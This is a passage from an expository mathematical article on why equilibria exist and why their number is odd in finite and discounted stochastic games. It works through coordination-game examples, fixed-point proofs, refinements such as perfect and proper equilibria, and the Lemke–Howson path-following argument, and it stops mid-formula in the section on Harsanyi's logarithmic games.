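# Existence and oddness of equilibria in one-shot and stochastic games

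## Games, equilibria and what it means to count them

Game theory uses mathematics to study decisions whose outcome depends on the choices of several people. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one. In the early 1970s Robert Wilson, Joachim Rosenmüller and John Harsanyi showed that almost every such game has a finite and odd number of them, as Hertling and Vujić recount in *Maximal number of mixed Nash equilibria in generic games* (2024).

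The second result, oddness, implies that almost every game has an equilibrium, because zero is even. It also provides a check on calculations, since anyone who has found exactly two equilibria of a typical game has missed at least one.

Both results concern games that people play once. In many situations, people choose repeatedly and today's choices change tomorrow's circumstances, as when two firms pump oil from the same field. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced a model of such situations, which *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes as the first general dynamic model of a game. Existence and oddness hold there too, but not all of the one-shot proofs carry over, and small examples are enough to see why.

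### One-shot games

A one-shot game consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose once, simultaneously. A player can pick an action outright (a pure strategy) or assign probabilities to the actions and draw one at random (a mixed strategy). Players randomise independently, and each wants the highest expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others.

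To check this definition, it is enough to compare a player's actions rather than all of their infinitely many mixed strategies, because a mixed strategy is a best reply exactly when every action it uses is a best reply. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) gives a short argument for this. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its actions, and the average reaches the maximum only if every action with positive weight does. A player whose best reply mixes two actions must therefore be indifferent between them, and the other players' probabilities create this indifference.

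In this coordination game, two players each choose A or B. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (A,A) and (B,B) are equilibria, since a player who deviates alone from either gets 0. If the opponent plays A with probability q, action A yields 2q and action B yields 1 − q. These are equal only at q = 1/3, and the same calculation applies to the other player, so there is one more equilibrium, in which each plays A with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. No equilibrium has only one player mixing, because each pure strategy has a single best reply, so the game has three equilibria in total.

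The mixed equilibrium puts the smaller probability on A, the better action, because the higher the payoff from A, the less often the opponent has to play it to keep the player indifferent.

The number of equilibria can depend on whether players may use mixed strategies, and oddness is a property of games in which they may. Blagojević and Schütte (2026), in *Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games*, open with two friends who get 5 each from a joint trip to an amusement park, 3 each from camping together and nothing if they split up. Blagojević and Schütte correctly count two equilibria, because the friends in their example cannot randomise. If the friends could randomise, there would be a third equilibrium, in which each chooses the park with probability 3/8.

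### A game with two equilibria, and what "almost every" means

Now let both players receive 1 at (A,A) and 0 everywhere else. If the opponent plays A with probability q, action A yields q and action B yields 0. A is therefore the only best reply when q > 0, and every strategy is a best reply when q = 0. So (A,A) and (B,B) are both equilibria, although at (B,B) each player is indifferent between the two actions. There are no other equilibria, because if either player uses A with positive probability, the other's only best reply is to play A for certain, and the first player's only best reply to that is also A.

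This game has two equilibria, an even number, so it is an exception to the oddness theorem. A small change in the payoffs can remove the exception, for example if both players receive a small amount ε at (B,B) instead of 0.

- If ε is positive, B becomes strictly worth matching, and a mixed equilibrium appears in which each plays A with probability ε/(1 + ε). The count is three.
- If ε is negative, A beats B whatever the opponent does, and only (A,A) remains. The count is one.

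As ε falls towards zero, the mixed equilibrium approaches (B,B). The two coincide at ε = 0, and neither exists when ε < 0. The number of equilibria is even only at ε = 0.

Von Stengel calls such a two-player game degenerate, meaning that some strategy using k actions has more than k pure best replies. Here the pure strategy B, which uses one action, has two.

The precise definition of "almost every" comes from Harsanyi's *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* (1973). The size of a game is the number of players and the number of actions each of them has. A game of a given size is a list of payoffs. With two players and two actions each, the list has eight numbers, so each game is a point in eight-dimensional space. A statement holds for almost every game if, for every size, the games that violate it form a closed set of measure zero. A set of measure zero has no volume, just as a line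 in a plane has no area. Because the set is closed, every game outside it has a neighbourhood of games that are also outside it. The exceptions to the oddness theorem have either an even number of equilibria or infinitely many. For example, if every payoff is zero, every strategy profile is an equilibrium.

Mathematicians also call such properties "generic", a word with two different senses. Haller and Lagunoff (1999), in *Genericity and Markovian Behavior in Stochastic Games*, distinguish between sets whose complement has measure zero and sets that are open and dense. The irrational numbers between 0 and 1 meet the first condition but not the second, since they are not an open set, and some open dense sets do not have full measure. Harsanyi's definition guarantees both properties. Haller and Lagunoff use only the first sense, and they leave open whether their theorem on stochastic games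 also holds in the second.

Generic theorems let every payoff vary freely, but an economic model usually ties payoffs together. Haller and Lagunoff give the example of alternating-move games, in which two firms take turns revising a price or a quantity. These games have measure zero among all stochastic games of their size, so a theorem about almost every game may not apply to any of them, and Haller and Lagunoff needed a separate paper to treat them. Generic theorems also hold the size of the game fixed. Adding a redundant action does not change the strategic situation, but it does change the dimension of the space of games being measured.

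The number of equilibria can be large as well as odd. Hertling and Vujić report that the maximum in generic two-player games with n actions per player is 1, 3, 7 and 15 for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. These values fit the formula 2ⁿ − 1, which Quint and Shubik conjectured, but the formula fails for n = 6, where it gives 63 and von Stengel found games with at least 75 equilibria. For three players with two actions each, the maximum is at least 9 and at most 16.

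### Games that go on

A finite discounted stochastic game, as Herings and Peeters (2000) describe it in *Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, adds a finite set of states to the one-shot game. In every period the players observe the current state and choose actions simultaneously. The state and the actions together determine the payoffs for that period and the probability of each possible next state. Play continues forever. A payoff t periods away is multiplied by δᵗ, where the discount factor δ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

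Players remember everything that has happened, so a strategy could depend on the whole history of play. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, and assigns one probability distribution over actions to each state. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, defend restrictions of this kind on the grounds that they give the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, and that aspects of the past with no bearing on current or future payoffs should not influence play. They also quote an objection from Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose a bargainer's stationary strategy is to demand half of the surplus, but the opponent has watched that bargainer demand 60 per cent for 17 periods in a row. The opponent must still expect a demand for half next time, which looks more like a refusal to learn than like simplicity. Maskin and Tirole answer that Rubinstein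 is describing players who are unsure of each other's preferences, and that this situation needs a different model that includes beliefs.

For counting, the great advantage of stationary strategies is that a profile of them is a finite list of numbers. Given such a profile σ, write Vᵢ(s) for player i's expected discounted total when play starts in state s. These values satisfy the value equation

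Vᵢ(s) = uᵢ(s, σ) + δ · Σ Pr(s′ | s, σ) · Vᵢ(s′),

where uᵢ is the expected current payoff and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. There is one such equation for each state, and because δ is below 1 the system has exactly one solution. (Haller and Lagunoff multiply current payoffs by 1 − δ, which rescales the values and leaves the equilibria alone.)

The value equation suggests a way to turn a long game into short ones. Each state has an auxiliary game, a one-shot game in which the payoff to each combination of actions is the current payoff plus δ times the expected value of the next state. It differs from other one-shot games only in that its payoffs contain the values, which depend on how the players will behave.

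A Markov perfect equilibrium is a profile of stationary strategies that are best replies to one another from every state, including states that play may never reach. To verify that a profile is one, it is enough to check deviations in a single period, even though players can deviate in many. A stationary profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when, in every state, it prescribes a Nash equilibrium of the auxiliary game built from the profile's own values.

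Suppose some elaborate deviation did raise a player's total payoff. Discounting makes payoffs in the distant future negligible, so the player could return to the original strategy after some late date and keep most of the gain. The last departure in this shortened deviation is a single-period deviation, because the original strategy governs everything after it. By assumption it gains nothing, so the player can drop it without loss. The same reasoning removes each earlier departure in turn, which leaves only the original strategy and contradicts the supposed gain.

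Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, prove the same point in another way. A player's value in a state is the average of the auxiliary payoffs of the actions that the player uses there. If no action yields more than this average, the average equals the maximum, and the player's values satisfy

V(s) = max over actions a of [current payoff from a + δ · expected V(next state)].

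The operation on the right-hand side multiplies the distance between any two candidate value functions by at most δ, so the equation has only one solution, and that solution is the best total the player can achieve against these opponents. No other stationary strategy can then do better, and neither can a history-dependent one, because a player facing stationary opponents always has a stationary best reply.

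Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, the theory of one person's decisions over time. The principle needs some version of discounting. Suppose a single player chooses a or b in every period forever and receives 1 if a comes up infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b earns 0, and no single change improves on it, even though always choosing a would earn 1. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, gives a condition that rules out such cases, called continuity at infinity, which requires that events in the distant future hardly affect payoffs. Every discounted game with finitely many states and actions satisfies it.

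### Three meanings of "perfect"

"Perfect" has three meanings in this literature, and authors often omit the qualifier that distinguishes them. Haller and Lagunoff, for instance, write "Perfect equilibrium" to mean subgame perfect equilibrium.

Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection requires an equilibrium to be robust to small mistakes. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of games in which players must play every action with at least some small positive probability, as those minimum probabilities go to zero. In the game with two equilibria above, (A,A) is trembling-hand perfect but (B,B) is not, because A is strictly better than B if the opponent plays A with any positive probability.

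A profile is subgame-perfect if it forms a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, which excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. The definition does not restrict how strategies depend on past play. Suppose two players repeat the coordination game for ever with discounting. "Play A until someone plays B, then play B for ever" is a subgame-perfect equilibrium when both follow it. So is any fixed schedule in which both play A or both play B in each round. There are uncountably many such schedules, so it makes no sense to ask whether the number of equilibria is odd.

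Markov perfection combines subgame perfection with the requirement that strategies depend on the state alone. The repeated coordination game has only one state, so its Markov perfect equilibria are the three equilibria of the one-shot game, each repeated forever. Markov perfection does not imply the trembling-hand property. When the game with two equilibria is repeated, choosing B in every period is Markov perfect, even though B would no longer be a best response if there were any chance of an opponent trembling.

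### A stochastic game solved in full

Let the players face the coordination game in state 1. If they play (A,A), they collect 2 each and the game ends, with nothing further to earn. After any other outcome they return to state 1 in the next period. The discount factor is 1/2. (Formally the end is a second state, where each player has one action and receives 0 for ever, so only behaviour in state 1 needs solving.)

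If V is a player's value in state 1, that player's payoff in the auxiliary game is 2 at (A,A), 1 + V/2 at (B,B) and V/2 when the actions don't match.

If both players always play A, the game ends at once and V = 2. A player who switches to B for one period gets V/2 = 1, which is less than 2, so this is an equilibrium. If both always play B, then V = 1 + V/2, which again gives V = 2. A player who switches to A for one period gets V/2 = 1, so this is also an equilibrium.

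For a mixed equilibrium, let the opponent play A with probability q. The two actions yield

A: 2q + (1 − q)V/2

B: (1 − q) + V/2.

A player who mixes must be indifferent, so both expressions must equal V. The second gives V = 2(1 − q). Substituting this into the first gives q² + 2q − 1 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is q = √2 − 1, about 0.414. The value V is then 4 − 2√2, about 1.17. The other player's indifference leads to the same equation, so both use the same probability.

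There are exactly three stationary equilibria. The only best reply to an opponent who always plays A is A, and the only best reply to one who always plays B is B, so a player can mix in equilibrium only if the opponent also mixes.

| Equilibrium | Probability of A | Value V | Auxiliary payoff at (A,A) | At (B,B) | At a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Always B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
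| Mixed | 0.414 | 1.17 | 2 | 1.59 | 0.59 |

The probability of A in the mixed equilibrium rises from 1/3 in the one-shot game to 0.414. Every outcome except (A,A) now carries a continuation worth 0.59. Coordinating on A therefore beats a mismatch by 1.41 instead of 2, while coordinating on B still beats it by 1, so the opponent has to play A more often to keep the player indifferent.

Two features of this example complicate the one-shot proofs. First, always A and always B generate the same auxiliary game, with payoffs of 2 for matching and 1 for a mismatch. Second, that game has a third equilibrium, in which both players mix evenly, that is not an equilibrium of the stochastic game. An equilibrium of an auxiliary game is an equilibrium of the stochastic game only if it yields the values used to build the auxiliary game. Mixing evenly yields 1.5, but this auxiliary game was built on a value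 of 2.

The other feature is that payoffs are no longer linear in a player's own probabilities. If one player plays A with probability p and the other with probability q, solving the value equation gives each of them

V = 2[2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / (1 + pq).

Against an opponent who mixes evenly, always playing A is worth 4/3 and always playing B is worth 1. Tossing a fair coin in every period is worth 1.2, more than the average of the two (about 1.17), because the coin affects how long the game lasts as well as the payoffs along the way. Herings and Peeters note that this failure of expected utility in stationary strategies creates technical difficulty, and Haller and Lagunoff cite it as a reason they could not simply apply Harsanyi's argument.

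For stochastic games, the existence question is whether there is always a stationary profile that is a Nash equilibrium, in every state at once, of the auxiliary games it generates. The oddness question is whether, with the players, actions, states, transition probabilities and discount factor fixed, the number of such profiles is finite and odd for almost every choice of payoffs. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium of each auxiliary game once the values are known, and the oddness theorem covers almost all games with given payoffs, but neither theorem determines the values.

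## Fixed-point proofs that one-shot games have equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so the strategy profile is a best reply to itself. We can therefore prove that an equilibrium exists by finding a function that maps each strategy profile to a strategy profile, and whose only fixed points are equilibria, then showing that it has a fixed point. Two theorems from topology give conditions under which a fixed point must exist.

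### The theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani

A fixed point of a function f is a point x with f(x) = x. By L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from a non-empty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. A set in such a space is compact if it is bounded and includes its own boundary, and convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

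The proof is short when S is the interval from 0 to 1. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so by continuity it equals 0 at some x, which is a fixed point. Higher dimensions need a longer argument. The conditions on S matter. A quarter turn of a ring moves every point, because the center of the rotation is not in the ring. Halving every number strictly between 0 and 1 also leaves no point fixed, because the interval excludes 0.

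The set of strategy profiles is the kind of set that the fixed-point theorems require. With two players and two actions each, a profile is a pair of probabilities, and the set of all profiles is a square. With more actions, each player's mixed strategies form a simplex, a generalization of a triangle to any dimension, and the set of profiles is the product of these simplices.

A player may have more than one best reply, but Brouwer's theorem applies only to functions with one value at each point. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to rules φ that assign to each point x of S a subset φ(x) of S. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some point x belongs to φ(x) if every φ(x) is non-empty and convex and φ has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if xₖ converges to x, yₖ converges to y, and each yₖ belongs to φ(xₖ), then y belongs to φ(x).

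Without convexity, φ could jump and have no fixed point. Let φ(x) be {1} for x below 1/2, {0} for x above 1/2, and the two-point set {0, 1} at x = 1/2. The graph is closed, but no x belongs to φ(x). If φ(1/2) is instead the interval from 0 to 1, then 1/2 is a fixed point.

### The 1950 proof

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) applied Kakutani's theorem to the best-reply correspondence, which assigns to each profile σ the set of profiles in which every player best-replies to σ. The proof takes about a page and consists of checking the theorem's conditions.

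Each set of best replies is non-empty because a player has finitely many actions, so at least one is best. It is convex because a player's best replies are exactly the mixtures of the best actions, and averaging two such mixtures gives another.

To show that the graph is closed, suppose σₖ converges to σ, τₖ converges to τ, and τₖ is a best reply to σₖ for every k. Then no strategy ρ earns a player more against σₖ than that player's part of τₖ does. Expected payoffs are polynomials in the probabilities, so they are continuous, and this weak inequality holds in the limit. Hence τ is a best reply to σ. Kakutani's theorem now gives a profile that is a best reply to itself.

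Nash thanked the mathematician David Gale for suggesting Kakutani's theorem. For two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Nash's existence result is equivalent to the main theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already established.

### The 1951 proof

In the coordination game, the best reply switches from B to A as the opponent's probability of playing A passes 1/3. This jump makes the best reply discontinuous, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply to it directly. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) instead used a continuous map that moves players only part of the way towards better actions, and called the resulting proof a considerable improvement on the earlier one.

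Write uᵢ(σ) for player i's expected payoff from the profile σ, and uᵢ(a, σ) for the payoff if player i switches to action a while everyone else stays put. The gain from action a is

gᵢ(a) = max(0, uᵢ(a, σ) − uᵢ(σ)),

which is positive only if a beats the player's current average. The map T then gives action a the new probability

σᵢ′(a) = [σᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)] / [1 + Σ gᵢ(b)],

where the sum runs over all of player i's actions b. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

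Suppose that both players in the coordination game choose A with probability 1/2. Action A then yields an expected payoff of 1 and action B yields 1/2, so the average is 3/4. The gain is 1/4 for A and 0 for B, so T changes the probability of A to (1/2 + 1/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 3/5 and the probability of B to 2/5. Because T changes the original profile, that profile is not an equilibrium. At the mixed equilibrium, both actions yield the same payoff, so both gains are zero and T leaves the profile unchanged.

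The fixed points of T are exactly the equilibria. At an equilibrium, no action beats the player's current payoff, so every gain is zero and T leaves the profile unchanged. Conversely, every fixed point is an equilibrium. A player's current payoff is a weighted average over the actions the player uses, so at least one of those actions yields no more than the average. Its gain is zero, and T divides its probability by 1 + Σ gᵢ(b). Since this probability is positive and T leaves it unchanged at a fixed point, the gains must sum to zero, which means that no action beats the player's current payoff. This holds for every player, so the profile is an equilibrium. Since T is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, and therefore an equilibrium does too.

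Nash also used the map T to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium that shares all the game's symmetries. If relabelling players and actions in some way leaves a game unchanged, T sends symmetric profiles to symmetric profiles. These profiles form a compact convex set, so Brouwer's theorem applies to them alone. For example, suppose two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. This game has two asymmetric equilibria, (A,B) and (B,A), and one symmetric equilibrium, in which both players choose each action with probability 1/2.

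*Persistent Equilibria in Strategic Games* (Kalai and Samet, 1984) similarly uses Kakutani's theorem to locate equilibria. If each player has a closed convex set of strategies that contains a best reply to every profile drawn from these sets, then at least one of those profiles is an equilibrium.

### Existence of trembling-hand perfect equilibria

Reinhard Selten proved in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that equilibria robust to some pattern of small mistakes always exist. For a one-shot game, the proof combines Kakutani's theorem with a limiting argument.

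In a perturbed game, each player must play every action with at least a small positive minimum probability, where each player's minimums add up to less than 1. Each player's permitted strategies form a smaller simplex inside the original one, and this smaller simplex is also compact and convex. A best permitted reply gives every inferior action exactly its minimum and divides the remaining probability among the best actions in any way that respects their minimums. The set of best replies is therefore non-empty and convex, and the closed-graph argument works as before. By Kakutani's theorem, the perturbed game has an equilibrium.

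Take a sequence of perturbed games whose minimums shrink to zero, and choose an equilibrium σₖ of each. The profiles σₖ need not converge, since consecutive choices may lie near different equilibria of the original game. But they all lie in a compact set, so some subsequence converges by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem. Its limit σ* is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium by definition.

We now show that σ* is a Nash equilibrium. If an action has positive probability in σ*, then far enough along the subsequence its probability in σₖ exceeds the shrinking minimum. Players play inferior actions with only the minimum probability, so this action must be a best reply to σₖ. By continuity, it is also a best reply to σ*.

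In the game that pays both players 1 at (A,A) and 0 elsewhere, each perturbed game has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose B with the minimum probability. These equilibria converge to (A,A), so the procedure removes the Nash equilibrium (B,B). Nash used this game as an example in 1951 and called (B,B) an "example of instability", but he did not develop a theory of instability.

Perfect equilibria also exclude weakly dominated strategies, those for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Because there are finitely many actions, from some point along the subsequence every action that σ* uses is a best reply to σₖ. A weakly dominated strategy can't be a best reply to σₖ, because σₖ gives positive probability to everything the opponents could do, which makes the dominated strategy strictly worse than its alternative. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*,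 notes that with two players every Nash equilibrium in undominated strategies is perfect, but that this can fail with more players.

Selten's theorem also covers finite games in which players move in turn and never forget what they once knew or did. The proof assigns each of a player's decisions to a separate agent with that player's payoffs, which gives a one-shot game with more participants. The agents make mistakes independently, so a player has to allow for their own later mistakes as well as those of others. Van Damme gives an example of an equilibrium that is perfect when the agents make separate mistakes but not when each player can make only one, in choosing a complete plan.

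### Proper equilibria

A perfect equilibrium has to withstand only one sequence of vanishing mistakes, and that sequence may be implausible. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, introduced a stronger notion, proper equilibrium, in which players make costlier mistakes much less often. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, presents an example of Myerson's that adds a third action to the game just discussed:

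| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| **C** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

The Nash equilibria are (A,A), (B,B) and (C,C). (C,C) is not perfect, because B weakly dominates C, but (B,B) has become perfect. If an opponent who intends to play B chooses A and C by mistake with probability ε each, A yields ε − 9ε = −8ε and B yields −7ε, so B is the best reply. This calculation assumes that the opponent chooses C as often as A, although at (B,B) switching to C lowers a player's payoff by 7 and switching to A leaves it unchanged.

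Myerson's definition excludes such mistakes. A profile is ε-proper if every action has positive probability and, whenever one action yields a player less than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero. Near (B,B), C yields less than A, so the opponent's probability of C is at most ε times that of A. The advantage of A over B is the opponent's probability of A minus twice that of C, which is positive when ε is below 1/2. Players then prefer A to B, so (B,B) is not proper and (A,A) is the only proper equilibrium.

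The existence proof again uses Kakutani's theorem, but replaces best replies with a different rule. The rule maps a profile σ to all strategies that give each of a player's m actions probability at least εᵐ/m and that satisfy the ε-properness condition for the payoffs against σ.

- Such strategies exist. If r of the player's actions do strictly better than action a, make the probability of a proportional to εʳ.
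- They form a convex set, because the requirements are linear inequalities in the player's own probabilities.
- The graph is closed. If a yields strictly less than b in the limit, it also does so at all nearby profiles, so the required inequality between their probabilities holds there and passes to the limit.

A fixed point is an ε-proper profile, and compactness yields a proper equilibrium as ε shrinks.

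Whether an equilibrium is perfect can depend even on an action that a player would never choose deliberately. In an example from *SF2972 Game Theory* (Weibull 2015), a potential entrant decides whether to enter a monopolist's market, and the monopolist decides whether to fight. If the entrant stays out, the monopolist gets 3 and the entrant gets 1. If the entrant enters, each gets 2 if the monopolist yields and 0 if it fights. It is a Nash equilibrium for the entrant to stay out and the monopolist to threaten to fight, but this equilibrium is not perfect, because yielding is better whenever entry has positive probability. Weibull then adds a third option for the entrant, which gives the entrant a loss of 1 or 2 and gives the monopolist 2 for fighting and 1 for yielding. If the monopolist considers this option more than twice as likely as entry, fighting becomes the better choice, and the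 equilibrium becomes perfect. It is still not proper, because entry is a less harmful mistake for the entrant than the third option.

### What the proofs rely on

Finite action sets ensure that best replies exist and that the set of mixed strategies is compact. If two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, there is no equilibrium, because a player can always do better by shifting probability to larger numbers. Equilibria do exist in some infinite games, and van Damme cites a 1952 theorem of Irving Glicksberg for those with compact action sets and continuous payoffs.

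The result about dominated strategies does not extend as far. Van Damme gives an example with continuous payoffs in which two players each pick a number between 0 and 1/2. The best reply to any number x is x/2, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. But 0 is dominated, because it always earns 0, while a positive number earns more whenever the opponent's number is positive. The result fails because the best replies approach 0 without reaching it, whereas with finitely many actions the limit action is itself a best reply to the profiles close to the limit.

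Both original proofs also need payoffs to be linear in each player's own probabilities. Consider matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 from the other if their actions match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players mix evenly. Now suppose there is a penalty for randomising, so that a player who chooses A with probability p loses p(1 − p). Payoffs are still continuous, but a player now does best by choosing one action for certain, whatever the opponent does. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the losing player would switch, so the game has no equilibrium.

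The proof by Kakutani's theorem fails because the set of best replies is not always convex. When the opponent mixes evenly, a player's best replies are A for certain and B for certain, but no mixture of the two. The proof that uses the map T fails because T has a fixed point that is not an equilibrium. If both players mix evenly, each receives −1/4, while either pure action would yield 0. Both actions therefore have a gain of 1/4, and T gives each the probability (1/2 + 1/4)/(1 + 1/2) = 1/2, the same as before. This cannot happen with linear payoffs, because a mixture's payoff is then the average of the payoffs of the actions in it, and those actions cannot all yield more than their average.

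Kakutani's theorem applies without full linearity if payoffs are quasi-concave, meaning that, for any target payoff, the strategies that earn a player at least that much form a convex set. This matters for stochastic games, where payoffs are not linear in a player's stationary strategy and Arlington Fink's extension of the existence theorem has to obtain convexity another way.

### Finding equilibria and counting them

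Brouwer's theorem guarantees that T has a fixed point, but applying T repeatedly need not lead to one. In ordinary matching pennies, suppose the player who wants to match chooses A with probability 0.6 and the other player chooses A with probability 0.5. Successive applications of T give (0.6, 0.417), (0.5, 0.357) and (0.389, 0.357), each farther from the equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5) than the last. Starting nearer does not help, because very close to the equilibrium each application multiplies the distance by about √2.

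The limit argument for perfect equilibria is no more practical for computing them, since it assumes an equilibrium of every perturbed game and a convergent subsequence of these equilibria, but gives no procedure for finding either. Nash solved a simplified three-player poker game in 1951 without using the fixed-point map. He eliminated dominated strategies, ruled out further cases by contradiction and solved the remaining algebraic equations. Computing fixed points is hard in general, and existence proofs of this kind do not make it easier.

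The proofs also don't determine how many equilibria there are, since they apply equally to games with two, three or infinitely many. In the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem, a continuous graph that starts above the diagonal and ends below it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The number of meeting points is odd if there are finitely many and the graph crosses from one side to the other at each. Proving oddness therefore requires information about how the graph behaves at these points, whereas the positions of its two ends are enough to prove existence.

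## Path-following proofs that the number is odd in one-shot games

A curve that has finitely many pieces, never branches and includes its end points consists of arcs, which have two ends each, and closed loops, which have none. It therefore has an even number of ends. To prove that a game has an odd number of equilibria, it is enough to construct such a curve whose ends are the game's equilibria and one other point.

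This parity principle also gives a way to find an equilibrium, since the arc that starts at the extra point must end at one. In *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory* (2006), Herings and Peeters illustrate this with a haunted house. Every room has at most two doors, and a visitor who comes in from outside may not turn back. Entering the same room twice would require a third door, so the visitor eventually reaches a room with only one door.

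### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson constructed such a curve for two-player games in 1964. Their method is easiest to follow in Lloyd Shapley's 1974 version, which labels every action. In the earlier coordination game, each player gets 2 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. Labels 1 and 2 stand for the row player's actions A and B, and labels 3 and 4 for the column player's A and B.

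The labels of a strategy are the player's own actions that it does not use and the opponent's actions that are best replies to it. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the two together have every label, because every action is then either unused or a best reply.

| Point | Labels if the row player uses it | Labels if the column player uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
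| B for certain | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| A with probability 1/3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Zero point | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |

The zero point gives no weight to any action, so it is not a strategy, but it has the labels of all the player's own actions. The pair of zero points therefore has all four labels without being a Nash equilibrium. This "artificial equilibrium" is the extra end of the curve.

To connect these points, let the row player's weights x₁ and x₂ be any non-negative numbers for which each of the column player's actions earns at most 1. In this game, that means 2x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, so the allowed weights form a rectangle with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0), (1/2, 1) and (0, 1). Dividing the weights by their sum turns every corner except (0, 0) into a strategy. For example, (1/2, 1) becomes (1/3, 2/3). Each side of the rectangle has one label, and each corner has the labels of the two sides that meet there.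 The column player has a similar rectangle. With more actions, the rectangles become polytopes, which are solids with flat faces in any number of dimensions.

The algorithm starts at the artificial equilibrium and gives up one label, say label 1.

1. The row player's point moves from zero along the side with label 2 until it reaches A, where it gains label 3.
2. Both players' points now have label 3. The column player's point gives it up by moving from zero along the side with label 4, and reaches A, where it gains label 1.
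3. All four labels are present again, so the path ends at the equilibrium (A,A).

This procedure is called complementary pivoting. When one player's point gains a label that the other player's point already has, the other point drops that label. Each move is a single pivot, as in linear programming.

The path cannot branch. A pair of corners that lacks only label 1 has exactly one duplicate label, and we can drop it from either player's corner, so there are two ways to move. From a pair with all the labels, the only move is to drop label 1. The pairs that lack at most label 1, and the moves between them, therefore form arcs and loops, and the ends of the arcs are the Nash equilibria and the artificial equilibrium. In the coordination game, one arc joins the artificial equilibrium to (A,A) and another joins (B,B) to the mixed equilibrium. Dropping label 2 instead would join the artificial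 equilibrium to (B,B), and (A,A) to the mixed equilibrium.

The argument assumes that the game is nondegenerate, so that no point has more labels than the player has actions. Otherwise a move could add two labels at once, and the path could fork. *A generalization of an oddness-theorem for bimatrix games* (Meister, 1984) extends the result to all two-player games with finitely many equilibria by proving that such games have an odd number of nondegenerate equilibria. For example, the game that pays both players 1 at (A,A) and 0 elsewhere has two equilibria, (A,A) and (B,B), but only (A,A) is nondegenerate.

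### More than two players

With three or more players, the expected payoff from an action involves products of the opponents' probabilities, so the indifference conditions are polynomial rather than linear, and curves replace the straight edges. Robert Wilson and Joachim Rosenmüller extended the Lemke–Howson argument to this case in 1971. Rosenmüller's paper is *On a Generalization of the Lemke–Howson Algorithm to Noncooperative N-Person Games*. *Geometry of the sets of Nash equilibria in mixed extensions* (Vujić, 2022) gives a modern account of their proof.

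Choose one player and one of that player's actions, c. Keep all the conditions for an equilibrium except one: the player may now use c even when it is worse than the best alternative. This removes one equation, so in a typical game the solutions form curves instead of isolated points. An arc can end in two ways:

- Action c becomes as good as the best alternative, or its probability falls to zero. The player no longer needs the exemption, so the end is an equilibrium of the game.
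- The probability of c reaches 1. The end is then an equilibrium of a smaller game, in which c is the player's only action.

A profile that is an equilibrium of both games is not the end of any arc. The remaining equilibria of the two games are the ends of the arcs, so together they are even in number. The two games' numbers of equilibria are therefore both odd or both even. Reducing one player after another to a single action eventually leaves a game with only one strategy profile, which is its only equilibrium, so the original game has an odd number of equilibria.

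In the coordination game, let c be the column player's action A. One arc starts at (B,B). The column player's probability of A can rise from 0 to 1/3 while the row player continues to play B. The row player is then indifferent between A and B, and can raise their probability of A from 0 to 1/3. This makes the column player indifferent too, and the arc ends at the mixed equilibrium. The third equilibrium, (A,A), belongs to both the original game and the smaller one.

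The proof works for sufficiently generic games, but as Vujić points out, neither Wilson nor Rosenmüller proved that such games exist. Wilson referred to Lemke and Howson's argument for two players, which does not extend easily to more players, and Rosenmüller did not discuss the question.

### Harsanyi's logarithmic games

Harsanyi closed this gap in 1973 with a different construction. He gave each player i the payoff

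Lᵢ(p, t) = (1 − t) · uᵢ(p) + t · Σ log pᵢ(a),

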